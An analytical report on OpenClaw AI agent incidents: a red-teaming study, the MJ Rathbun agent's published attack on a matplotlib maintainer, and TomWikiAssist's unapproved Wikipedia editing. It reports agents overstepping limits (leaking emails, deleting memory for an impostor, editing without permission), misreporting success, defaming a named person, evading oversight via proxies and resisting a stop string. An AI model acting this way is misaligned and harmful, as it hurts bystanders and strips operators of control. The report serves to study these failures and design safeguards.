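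In six of the cases, the agent's owner suffered most of the harm. An agent called Ash disabled its owner's email program to protect a secret that somebody else had asked it to keep. It reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still in the mailbox. Two agents kept a growing file on one correspondent without telling their owner, whose mail server stopped working after ten large attachments. Ash mistook an impostor for its owner, deleted its own memory files and gave the impostor control. After a researcher complained that Ash had published his name without his consent, Ash gave in to a series of demands until it agreed to leave the server and stopped answering people uninvolved in the dispute. The company behind Kimi cut off replies on politically sensitive subjects, showing only an "unknown error".

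In the sixth, a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages, which started a loop that lasted at least nine days. During that time they began designing a system for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested, and Flux set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. The team staged this after a false alarm in which an owner, himself an AI researcher, saw two of his agents replying to each other, panicked and took one of them down. He had not been able to tell that a person was prompting them every few messages.

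In four cases, agents harmed other people. Ash gave a stranger the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then sent him the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused to hand over a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it, along with bank and medical details. Ash also followed rules planted by an outsider, removing people from the Discord server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It sent everyone on its mailing list a fabricated accusation against a named man. In the eleventh case, which was mostly a success, one agent taught another to download research papers.

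The team set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. They attacked the agents on purpose and say they do not mean to criticise an unfinished product. In five further tests the agents avoided such failures, and one refused to forge the sender of an email however the request was framed. But the researchers were better protected than most users because their agents ran on separate machines, while an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach all the files and passwords there.

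Shapira and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents having no reliable sense of whom they serve or might affect, so they tend to satisfy whoever is most insistent. On the paper's scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, a level 2 agent can carry out defined sub-tasks, and a level 3 agent also recognises when to hand over to a person. They judge that OpenClaw agents take actions suited to level 4 with the understanding of level 2. If so, the framework has to supply some of the caution the model lacks, at least when the user does not know enough to supply it.

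### What a framework maker owes

Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault when Ash disabled the email program. They list the stranger, the agent, the owner, OpenClaw's developers and the company that trained the model as possible answers, but leave the question open. OpenClaw's developers never saw the conversation, so the default settings were their main influence on it.

Any obligations that OpenClaw's developers have also apply to the developers of similar projects. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) treats the program as one of a large family of such projects, which make different assumptions about how much autonomy and isolation an agent should have.

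**Warnings** are the easiest measure to adopt, and OpenClaw has some. One of its maintainers, known as Shadow, wrote on Discord that anyone who can't understand how to run a command line should not use it. In Suzuki Shoten's *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong*, a user whose agent ran out of control at 3 a.m. notes that the software requires an option called "--accept-risk" because the agent has full access to the computer. The user had presumably accepted that risk, but this didn't prevent the incident. The warnings also concern the user's own machine, and a user can't accept risks on behalf of other people, such as the 300 musicians his agent is about to email.

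**Safer defaults** would do more, and the most useful is probably the rule that would have suited Sage, which is to require approval for an agent's first message to anyone. OpenClaw's pairing step already does something similar for people who write to the agent. An owner whose agent deals with three new people a day would have only three requests to approve, so he might still read them. An agent that can run any command could find another way to send a message, which is a reason to make it ask before running commands as well, or to confine it to a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer. OpenClaw 2.0, which the foundation released on 30 August 2026, made installation easier but still does not turn the sandbox on by default.

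**Spending caps** mainly protect the user. If an email costs an agent two cents, a cap of $5 a day still lets it email 250 strangers daily. A cap would not have ended the nine-day conversation either, since that used only about 60,000 tokens, half of what a single heartbeat check used in Notebookcheck's example. Caps are still worth having because they stop runaway spending and are easy to set. To protect strangers, the framework should also cap the number of messages an agent sends to new people.

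**Automatic stops** would have ended that conversation, but a detector for repeated actions might have missed it because the messages kept changing. A simpler rule would be to pause any agent whose owner has not written to it for, say, three days. This rule doesn't require judging what the agent is doing, and an owner who comes back can restart it with one message. Some people want an agent they can forget about for a month, and they would have to change the setting. Since agents sometimes report success when they have failed, the program should also notify the owner using its own records, not the agent's summary.

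### The case for leaving it to the user

OpenClaw is free and open source. It keeps its files on the user's machine and lets the user pick the model, which appeals to people who don't want a large company supervising their assistant. The developers would have to build a different, less private product to monitor their users.

It is also arguably unfair to blame developers for what owners do with their agents. Few people blame the developers of email programs for spam. A volunteer who publishes code cannot foresee every use of it, and if he had to answer for all of them he might publish nothing, while companies with lawyers carried on. The owner chose the agent's goal and connected its accounts, and the worst flood of comments on Moltbook seems to have been deliberate.

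This is a good argument against holding developers responsible for everything their users do, and against banning such tools, but a weaker one about defaults. An email program sends nothing until its user writes a message and presses "send", whereas OpenClaw's developers set it to wake up every half hour with the power to act. They have already chosen how it treats strangers, and choosing differently would take no freedom from users, who could still change the setting.

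The harder objection is that strict defaults may not last. People want agents that work unattended, and with 47,700 copies of the code in circulation, someone can always offer a version without approval prompts. Some users would switch to it, but most careless users would probably keep the version they first installed. Luo, for example, did not seek out a program to sign him up for a dating site. Users who do turn the protections off have chosen to do so, and it is reasonable to hold them responsible for that choice.

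## MJ Rathbun: an agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Its operator had given it a combative personality file, told it to answer people without asking first, and stayed anonymous. Much of what happened is on the public record, but whether the operator ordered the attack is still in dispute.

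### From a closed request to an attack

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, downloaded about 130 million times a month. Volunteers called maintainers, including the engineer Scott Shambaugh, decide which changes go into it. They had been receiving a lot of poor code written with AI. In a passage quoted in 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, Shambaugh explains that they responded by requiring every contribution to have a human behind it who could show that they understood the change.

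Shambaugh had found a way to make one operation slightly faster. He wrote it up with measurements and left it as a first task for newcomers, although he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that making the change himself would have taken less time than describing it. Rathbun made the change in three places and submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). It reported cutting the time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. Shambaugh closed the request, commenting that the task was for human contributors.

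The agent attacked Shambaugh about two hours after submitting the code. It searched his GitHub record and found at least seven of his speed improvements that matplotlib had accepted, including one of 25%. It then published a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", calling him a hypocrite who had acted out of ego and fear of competition. According to Shambaugh, the post presented invented details as fact and used personal information that the agent had found elsewhere on the web. The agent also linked to the post under the closed request. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates these events to 11 February.

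The charge of hypocrisy was weak, since Shambaugh had discovered the improvement he was supposedly too insecure to accept. The maintainers later decided against the change because the gain depended too much on the machine. Some readers still thought the maintainers should have judged the code before its author, and perhaps that would have avoided the quarrel. Others, commenting on Slashdot's *Autonomous AI Agent Apparently Tries to Blackmail Maintainer Who Rejected Its Code*, pointed out that the agent had threatened nothing and that programmers often write angry posts about each other. They are right that "blackmail" is the wrong word, but people who write such posts usually have a name or a reputation to lose, and others can argue with them.

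Rathbun later posted an apology but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh published his own account, which drew more than 150,000 readers. He estimates that about a quarter of the commenters he saw sided with the agent, mostly in discussions that linked only to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story but had to retract its article because it included quotations from Shambaugh that ChatGPT had made up. The journalists were responsible for that mistake, but it shows how quickly whoever starts a story about a named person can lose control of it.

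### What the operator admitted

About six days after the attack, the operator posted an anonymous statement, part of which Shambaugh reproduces, on the agent's blog. They described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them, submit the fixes, and set its own reminders for almost everything. Their messages to it were usually five to ten words long, such as "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want".

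The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. One sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a missing "not". The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* that the operator also apologised, though Shambaugh found the apology half-hearted.

As a precaution, the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. They also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. The isolation didn't protect the people whose projects the agent visited, and the separate accounts and mix of providers made it harder for them to find out whose agent it was.

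Two of the operator's other choices mattered more. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent had been bringing at least some of its dealings with strangers to a person, who told it to stop. The operator had also instructed it to blog frequently, so that they could read the posts "rather then getting messages", which meant they were using a public website as an activity log. As one Slashdot reader remarked, an agent told to blog about its work will blog about a rejection too. A private log would have kept the operator just as well informed, and only they would have seen the complaint about Shambaugh, which they could have ignored.

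The operator evidently didn't read the blog closely, or read it and carried on, though a reader needed no technical skill to see that something had gone wrong. The agent's next post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), describes the attack under the heading "Counterattack". It includes the commands for searching Shambaugh's record, labelled "Research the target", and the lesson "Research is weaponizable". The first planned next step is to watch whether he "responds or doubles down".

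When the agent reported the hostile reaction to its comment, the operator wrote back "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator has not explained why.

### An ordinary personality file

The operator also published the agent's personality file, which begins by calling the agent "a scientific programming God". It later includes the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and advises the agent to hold strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" tells the agent not to be an asshole and not to leak private things, then adds that "Everything else is fair game."

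The line about bullying seems most likely to have mattered, because it encourages the model to treat a refusal as intimidation. The free-speech line could have made publishing seem like the right response. This is an inference from how well the lines fit what happened. To test it, someone would have to put the same agent through a simulated rejection many times, with and without each line, and count the attacks. They would also need to know the agent's model, which the AI Incident Database lists as unknown.

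Rathbun's file has no line about asking before acting publicly, and that omission may matter as much as what the file contains. OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md* includes the line "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for" in a copy from May 2026, and "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" in the July version. Both copies are later than the attack, so the February default may have been different.

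OpenClaw's developers may have contributed to this. Their *SOUL.md personality guide*, for users who find their agent bland, advises putting boundaries in the file but not "a security policy dump". It includes a prompt that users can paste in to make the agent rewrite its own file. The prompt calls for strong opinions and compulsory brevity, in wording almost identical to Rathbun's, and tells the agent to delete any rule that could appear in an employee handbook. "Ask before acting externally" is such a rule. If the prompt already existed in February and the operator used it, the agent could have deleted the most useful sentence in the file without the operator noticing.

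Shambaugh was struck by how unremarkable the file is. Getting a model to behave badly usually requires jailbreaking it with elaborate prompts that get around its refusals, and this file contains nothing of the kind. 12 Grams of Carbon calls it "a very tame configuration". That is slightly generous, since an agent told never to back down will probably get into arguments, but nothing in the file suggests researching a person and publishing an attack on his character.

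An ordinary file is more worrying than a malicious one would have been. If a file like this one can lead to an attack, an operator who means no harm, and who has told the agent not to be an asshole, still has to check what the agent does. A norm against writing malicious files would be enough only if the attack required one, and most operators would already be following that norm. This argument assumes the agent acted without orders. If the operator secretly told it to attack Shambaugh, the file explains very little.

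### Did anyone order it?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an autonomous agent.

For the first, Shambaugh points to activity data showing that Rathbun worked on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. The research and long posts came too fast for a person to have produced them by hand. The posts read like AI text, whereas the operator's own statement has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers only after the attack. It also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone who wanted to cause trouble.

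For the second, Shambaugh notes that the operator is anonymous and could have invented the whole statement, including the personality file. They could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours. They may have wanted attention, and they waited six days to come forward. They may also have had a financial motive, since someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, although Shambaugh thinks opportunists were behind the coin.

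He has little evidence for the third, except that nothing like this had happened before and that people seemed to be behind many of the accounts on Moltbook. But Rathbun looks like an agent by Li's test of regular posting.

The activity data is good evidence against a person typing everything by hand, but it hardly helps decide between the other two possibilities. An operator could have written "post something about this guy" at hour eight and left everything else to the agent, and the public record would look the same. The AI prose shows that an AI wrote the text, but not who wanted it written. Almost all the evidence on that question comes from the operator and the agent. In the comment about its guidance, the agent also stated that it had deployed itself. The versions of the personality file in the operator's statement and in a post by the agent do match, but the operator could publish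 on that blog too. The 75% is a reasonable guess, but it rests on less evidence than the length of Shambaugh's list suggests.

Sceptics questioned early on whether the agent had acted on its own. Willison, in *12th February 2026*, thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that a person could also trivially prompt one to do it while staying in full control. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) wrote that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog found the attack so different in tone from the agent's other posts that they suspected a person was role-playing through it.

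Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether someone prompted the attack. If someone did, harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace, and if nobody did, software attacked a person who stood in its way. One of his readers objected that this view lets people pass off deliberate abuse as a malfunction. The reader is right about blame, because ordering an attack is worse than failing to notice one. And as long as people tend to treat "the agent did it" as an excuse, operators who order attacks have good reason to say it.

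Who decided to publish the post affects the operator's duties much less than their blame. If the agent acted alone, the operator should have read the post before it went up. If they ordered or approved it, they are effectively its author. Either way, the operator is responsible for it, and after publication they should have taken the post down and given Shambaugh some way to reach them. Even a person posing as an agent would owe him that. Only the duty to switch off the agent depends on there being one.

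A log of the operator's messages would settle most of the dispute. Shambaugh asked for the history of the agent's instruction file, but the operator could not tell him when "Don't stand down" or "Champion Free Speech" was added. The operator had connected the agent to Moltbook early on, and they say the agent changed the file over time. Shambaugh thinks the most likely explanation is that the operator wrote some of the lines and the agent added others. Operators who let an agent edit its own instructions could at least keep the old versions. This takes almost no effort, and it would also protect operators who are telling the truth.

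### Who could have stopped it

The operator had the most chances to prevent or limit the harm. They could have kept the agent from publishing without approval, read the blog the next morning, or shut the agent down when it reported that people were angry.

The model providers could have stopped the attack only while a model was writing it. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites, though someone who asked for a heartfelt reply to discrimination might get further. The use of several providers does not fully excuse them, because whichever model wrote the post probably had the research on Shambaugh in its context and could have declined. Switching providers would, however, have hidden a pattern of behavior over several days. If the model ran on the operator's own computer, no provider was involved.

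GitHub hosted the pull request, the agent's account and the blog, so it could have removed everything at once. But a host generally learns of such a post only when someone complains, and then has to decide whether it is abusive or just rude. Shambaugh also did not want the account deleted, because he needed a public record of what had happened. He asked GitHub to preserve the account and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The account went quiet around that time.

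Matplotlib's maintainers could close the pull request but could not control the agent's blog. OpenClaw's developers could not switch off a program on somebody else's machine. Shambaugh wrote in his first post that whoever deployed an agent is "in theory" responsible for it, but in practice he could not find out whose computer it was on. Setting up OpenClaw requires no identification, and Moltbook asked only for an unverified account on X. The agent's name did not identify its owner either, since Mary Jane Rathbun was a zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943.

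The companies involved may have known more than Shambaugh about who owned the agent. A provider that charges for a model normally has payment details, and GitHub has at least an email address. But he didn't know which provider to ask, and companies don't usually give a customer's details to a stranger who complains. He could only appeal publicly for the owner to come forward and write a rebuttal, which he spent hours on that same day. He could do this because he knew how OpenClaw agents work and had recognised the author as one, so he wasn't afraid that an obsessive person might come to his house. He had also removed his details from data brokers long before. He was better prepared than most people would have been, but he still told the operator that the affair had "completely upended my life".

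### Reading before publishing

An operator should read anything an agent writes about a named person before the agent publishes it, because publication is hard to undo. The operator can revert bad code, but deleting a post does nothing about the people who have already read it or the articles that cite it.

A rule that a person must review an agent's first message to anyone would have suited Sage, but it would not have caught the attack on Shambaugh. A blog post isn't a message to anybody, and the agent's comment to him contained only a few words and a link. The rule also has to cover publications.

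Agents that work on shared code mention people constantly, so holding every text with a name in it would send the operator too many requests. A workable rule would let the agent answer questions about its code in the thread where they were asked, but hold for approval anything that discusses a person's character or motives or is posted outside that thread. A second model could sort the texts. It would sometimes miss a subtle insult, but it would almost certainly have caught a post with Shambaugh's name in the title. Reading 1,100 words takes about five minutes, and an operator who doesn't have that time can tell the agent not to write about people, or keep its blog private.

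The operator could have held the draft and learned just as much about what an agent does by itself, which was the purpose of the experiment, because everything interesting about the agent's behaviour was in the text before anyone else saw it.

### Stopping at the first sign of harm

When the operator learned that people were upset, they sent the agent a five-word correction. That might be a sensible first step with an employee, but the operator had no grounds for thinking it would fix the problem, because they didn't know why the agent had written the post and still didn't a week later. The agent attacked nobody else, but that doesn't do much to excuse the operator, since nobody could have counted on it at the time.

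Pausing the agent would have done almost no harm, because it was a hobby project with no customers or deadlines, and the bugs it was fixing could wait. An operator whose agent runs a company's customer service has more to lose, and might reasonably switch off only the part that went wrong. For an agent like Rathbun, a complaint from a named person should be enough reason to pause it until the operator has read what it did.

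Pausing an agent after each complaint could give anyone who dislikes it a way to shut it down. In the laboratory tests of OpenClaw agents, one agent gave in to repeated demands from a researcher who said it had wronged him. Here, though, the operator would decide how to respond instead of the agent. They would pause the agent, look into the complaint, and restart the agent if the complaint was baseless. A flood of false complaints would be a nuisance, and an operator could then reasonably stop pausing for each one, as long as they kept reading them.

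Stopping the agent also shouldn't mean wiping it. Shambaugh wanted the account and the file's history kept, because they were the only evidence of what had happened. The operator could have saved a copy of the post, taken it down, and left everything else in place.

### Being reachable

All this helps little if the person harmed can't find the operator. Shambaugh calls for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. 12 Grams of Carbon says there is no obvious point at which to regulate a program that people run on their own machines, and suggests making model providers check who their customers are, as banks do. These checks would cover many operators, but not those who run the model itself at home.

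There is a good case against making operators publish their names. The operator called the reaction "the mob", and an angry crowd is a bad judge of how much punishment carelessness deserves. Shambaugh himself found clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he didn't want a witch hunt. Anonymity has also long protected people online who have done nothing wrong.

But Shambaugh didn't need the operator's name on the first day. He needed someone to read his complaint and switch the agent off, which an anonymous person can do. In his appeal, he invited the operator to write to him anonymously and to prove they ran the agent by sending him a unique key, then posting the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts. An operator could make such contact easier by putting a contact address in the agent's profile and checking it every day. This costs nothing, and it's hard to think of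 an honest reason to refuse.

A contact address doesn't make anyone accountable for harm, and an operator can ignore it. For serious cases somebody has to know who the operator is, even if the public doesn't, and the host is the obvious candidate because it already controls the accounts. Accountability is easier in communities that know their members. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes that if agents began writing for the magazine or sitting exams for actuaries, the profession would quickly identify and discipline whoever had made them. GitHub can't do that because anyone can open an account.

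A malicious operator would give a false address, but a host can check an address by writing to it and suspend the agent's account if nobody answers within a day or two. Under that rule, Rathbun's operator would have had to answer or lose the account, most likely within the week.

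## TomWikiAssist: Wikipedia's approval rules and speed limits

Wikipedia has long required a person to answer for each automated account, a rule that might have helped Shambaugh. Anyone who wants to run a bot (a program that edits by itself) on the English-language site must first name the editor responsible for it and get permission. In March 2026 volunteers found the agent TomWikiAssist writing articles there without permission.

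### How a bot gets permission

As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy treats a program as a bot if it needs no further human decisions after launch. The operator creates a separate account for it, usually with a name ending in "Bot", then files a public request stating precisely what the bot will do, how often it will run and how fast. Applicants should be editors in good standing with experience of that kind of task. They must show that the bot is harmless and useful, and that other editors want the task done.

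The Bot Approvals Group, volunteers who have written and run bots, considers the request, and any editor can comment. A member of the group typically approves a short trial. The operator checks every trial edit and fixes the mistakes. If the group is satisfied, it approves the task, and one of the site's senior volunteers adds a "bot" flag to the account. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. It makes sense to check bots before flagging them, because a flagged bot gets less scrutiny than a new human editor.

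Approved tasks tend to be narrow. For example, in the request *Android Mouse Bot req3*, the operator proposed a single run, at seven edits a minute, to add the setting "place=top" to notices about trivia. An operator who later wants the bot to do something quite different usually has to apply again.

After approval, the operator must still repair any damage the bot causes and answer questions promptly and politely on Wikipedia, but should not reply from the bot's account. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can press, though the policy only recommends one. Administrators may block an unapproved bot without warning. A bot should make at most 20 edits a minute unless the group has explicitly approved more.

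### An agent without permission

The fullest account is *TomWikiAssist*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about the encyclopedia. The agent began editing in the first week of March, although it later claimed to have been editing for weeks. It used Claude as its model and ran on OpenClaw or, according to the agent's own blog, NanoClaw. It edited existing pages and wrote several new ones, including articles on Long Bets (a site for long-range wagers) and two ideas from AI safety research. The Wikipedian judged the Long Bets article a competent summary that would pass a casual review.

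Volunteers review every new article on Wikipedia, and on 6 March they recognised the agent's style as AI writing. The agent promptly admitted that it was an AI agent and added a notice to its user page. In a blog post, *Being Flagged* (tom-assistant, 2026), it conceded that it should have disclosed this at the start. One editor posted a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude, and the agent went quiet. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account as an unapproved bot. *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026), a report in the volunteers' newspaper, describes this as the first time Wikipedia's editors had blocked a self-declared AI agent.

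The agent had argued that the bot policy did not apply because an AI agent is something more than a bot. This argument is weak because the policy's definition depends on whether a person still makes decisions after launch, and an agent that picks its own subjects leaves a person less to decide than a script does. The agent also seems to have known about the approval process. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent later admitted skipping the process because it was slow.

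Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, where editors leave messages for them. A few days later Lebleu asked there what the agent was for, and the agent answered at length, giving its operator's full name. An editor posted the string again, this time without effect. The agent responded with a formal complaint accusing that editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker" (a slur for robots), harassment for using the string, and a personal attack on its operator for asking who the operator was. It could not post on the noticeboard for such complaints, so it asked uninvolved editors to file the complaint there. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page too.

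In a 12 March blog post, *The Interrogation* (tom-assistant, 2026), the agent called the block "Fair" but objected that editors had barely discussed its edits and had asked who ran it and whether that person had told it to edit Wikipedia. It considered the second question "not a policy question".

TomWikiAssist was a bot, or very close to one, and Wikipedia's bot policy holds the operator responsible for everything a bot does. It requires the operator's account to be easy to find on the bot's user page, but it does not require a real name. The editor who asked for the operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, and then emailed to ask whether the operator was writing, was going beyond the policy. Wikipedia's rule is a workable answer to the worry about angry crowds in the Rathbun case, because an operator can be fully answerable under a pseudonym. TomWikiAssist instead published a man's name,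 which editors are strictly forbidden to do to one another, and that man did not reply to anyone on the site.

The editor's use of the string is harder to judge. The first attempt came before the block and was a reasonable way to halt an unapproved bot. By the second, the agent could edit only its talk page, so there was little left to protect. The editor also found evidence in the agent's public code that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. If so, the operator responded to a host's attempt to stop his agent by making it harder to stop, when he could have switched it off or come to the talk page himself. An operator who dislikes such methods can give the host a better one by following the policy's suggestion that a bot check a particular page before it acts, so that any editor can stop it by changing that page. An agent's harness could do this too, so that stopping the agent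 wouldn't depend on the model's cooperation.

### What the operator reviewed

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI software for financial modelling. He told 404 Media that important things were missing from Wikipedia and that he thought his agent could do a decent job of adding them, as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). According to ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), he asked the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting and stopped following it closely after the first few edits. He had worried that it would make mistakes, and he found some of its articles strange.

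Jacobs did not much mind the block but thought the editors' methods were excessive. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him saying people seemed "really quite disoriented and terrified". He told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. As with Rathbun, readers could not tell from the agent's posts how much of the indignation was its operator's idea.

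Jacobs knew about Rathbun. The description of the blog's code, tom-assistant's *Tom's Blog*, requires every post to wait 24 to 48 hours and Jacobs to review it before it goes up. It gives the Rathbun affair as an example of what the delay should prevent. Rathbun's operator should have taken nearly the same precaution. But the rule applied only to the agent's own blog, which few people read. The agent's edits to Wikipedia, one of the most widely read sites in the world, went live at once, and the agent wrote that Jacobs learned about them "the same way the editors did".

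Jacobs could have reviewed a handful of articles in perhaps an hour. He would probably have caught the strange ones, but he might have missed subtler errors, and he might still not have known that he needed permission.

### HermeneuticMind

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, to the administrators. It made AI-written edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings, and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. It disclosed nothing and stopped when editors confronted it. Administrators blocked the account.

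Lebleu told 404 Media that the editors had been lucky with TomWikiAssist because it was open about itself, while other agents have a reason to hide, since disclosure leads to a block. This is a drawback of requiring approval, because an operator who wants an agent's edits to survive does better by not disclosing the agent, at least until someone notices.

Undisclosed agents are also hard to notice. Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing cites research in which people who use language models heavily could tell whether an article was AI-written about 90% of the time. The page concludes that an expert like this who tags ten pages has probably accused one human writer wrongly, but that is only right if about half of the pages the expert checks are AI-written. If only 100 of 1,000 new articles are AI-written, an expert who is right 90% of the time about both kinds will tag 90 of the AI articles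 and 90 of the 900 human ones. Half of the accusations will then be false. The rarer undisclosed agents are, the more innocent editors people will accuse while looking for them.

### What a speed limit does

The norm of 20 edits a minute amounts to 28,800 a day. An agent that makes 40 edits in two and a half weeks, an ordinary pace for a hobbyist, averages about 2.3 a day, so it could edit 12,000 times as fast before it reached the norm. The Wikipedian reports that TomWikiAssist kept to a human pace and volume, although it described itself as "editing at scale". It also stayed well below the level at which Wikipedia requires approval for mass article creation, which editors have loosely put at 25 or 50 articles.

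In February, editors had started a long discussion of how well Wikipedia was protected against agents. Some thought the existing section on "bot-like editing" was enough. Others answered that it covers fast or large-scale editing, and that an agent need not do either. However, bots need approval whatever their speed, so the rules did cover TomWikiAssist. The difficulty was detecting it. Editors found it through the review of new articles, which does not depend on editing speed. An agent that only changed a few sentences in old articles would have avoided that review.

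Speed limits address a different problem, which is how much damage a faulty bot can do before anyone notices. Wikimedia user Vituzzu (2016) proposed relaxing the delay built into a popular program for running bots because the servers had become much faster. A developer replied that the delay also gives people a chance to review the edits when a bot malfunctions disastrously. If a faulty bot damages every page it edits and nobody notices for an hour, it will damage 1,200 pages at 20 edits a minute, or 36,000 at ten a second. An editor who needs 15 seconds to undo each edit would take five hours to repair the 1,200 pages and 150 hours to repair the 36,000.

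Agents can malfunction in this way too, and Lebleu worries about this. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," he told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The limit is therefore still useful, but 20 edits a minute is far too high for an agent that writes prose. That rate suits a bot that repeats the same small change, because a person can check a hundred of its edits by looking at five, which doesn't work for articles. For new accounts that write text, a limit of a few edits an hour would hardly affect human beginners and would keep an unnoticed agent's edits few enough for volunteers to undo.

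### Other things to count

A rate limit can count anything an agent does too much of, and who can enforce it depends largely on what it counts.

| What the limit counts | Who can enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Edits or posts per hour | The host, or the framework maker through default settings | A slow agent never reaches it |
| First messages to strangers | The framework maker, or the company that provides the email account | An operator can change the settings or use several email accounts |
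| New accounts | The host | An operator can connect from many addresses |
| Money spent on the model | The operator, or the company that supplies the model | Many harmful actions are cheap |
| Work waiting for review | The host | An operator can divide the work among several accounts |

Hosts already have some tools for limiting speed. MicroWiki's *Rate limits*, from a small wiki that runs on the same software as Wikipedia, explains that the software can cap how fast one account or internet address can edit. The software enforces this cap, whereas Wikipedia's speed norm for bots is only a rule. A cap for each address would not have done much about HermeneuticMind, which had access to many addresses.

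The most promising limit is probably the last one, on volunteers' time, because that is what agents use up. If a reviewer needs half an hour to check a new article with ten citations, an agent that writes one every hour creates 12 hours of work a day for other people. If the software refused a third article from any new account while two were still waiting, the agent could never have more than an hour of volunteers' work outstanding, and it would have to wait when reviewers were busy. Unlike a fixed number of edits, this limit adjusts to how many reviewers are available. It would also slow down prolific human newcomers, so a host would want to lift it once an account had a record of good work.

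An operator could apply the same limit to an agent without the host's help. Jacobs could have set his harness to stop after one article until someone had reviewed it.

### The rule on AI-written text

When TomWikiAssist was editing, Wikipedia already had a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. Editors had adopted it on 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025). The guideline covered the agent's new articles but not its changes to existing ones.

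On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors replaced their guideline on writing articles with large language models with a much broader rule. It prohibits using the models to generate or rewrite article content, because such text often violates the site's core policies. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the two exceptions. Editors may have a model suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, as long as it adds no content, and they may use one to translate articles from other languages. A person has to check the result in both cases.

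Library Learning Space (2026) gives the vote as 40 to 2. Adair writes only that more than 40 editors took part, which is consistent with that count. The exact count matters less than it would in an election, because Wikipedia's editors settle rules by discussion and consensus.

TomWikiAssist did not cause the rule change, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, though people may well remember it that way. Editors had been handling more and more reports about AI text and were "being overwhelmed", one says in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Lebleu, who proposed the rule, had seen earlier attempts fail because editors were divided. He told 404 Media that by March cautious optimism was turning into "genuine worry" (quoted in Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*).

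The new guideline covers text, so a person who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article breaks it even without running a bot. The bot policy remained the main rule for agents. An agent that repairs dead links, for example, writes no prose and so isn't affected by the guideline, but it still needs approval. Another editor complained to 404 Media that his colleagues had rejected or weakened several proposals for dealing with agents and AI text.

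### Code projects

Software projects on GitHub face the same question, but in a project like matplotlib, a maintainer must approve every change in advance, whoever made it. A bad contribution from an agent therefore can't damage the software unless a maintainer makes a mistake. Edits to Wikipedia normally appear at once, and volunteers undo bad ones later.

A maintainer still has to sort and review incoming code, which Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged “openclaw”*, calls a thankless task. Matplotlib's rule that a human must understand each change addresses that burden. The rule requires no application or trial and lets people use AI as much as they like, but it rules out an agent working alone. TomWikiAssist's operator could not have met it, since he had not read the edits.

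Matplotlib's rule is easier to comply with than Wikipedia's and probably suits most small projects, which have nobody to staff an approvals group. But a person can claim to understand code they have never read. A maintainer can check by asking a question or two, but that takes more time, and the agent may write the answers. Wikipedia's bot policy is better here because the community gets to know the operator before the work starts.

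GitHub could do more than any one project, because an agent that one maintainer turns away can go straight to the next. TomWikiAssist also worked outside Wikipedia. The index of its blog, tom-assistant's *Tom’s Notes* (2026), lists a post on what it got wrong when contributing to a project called Chessguessr.

### Approval or merit

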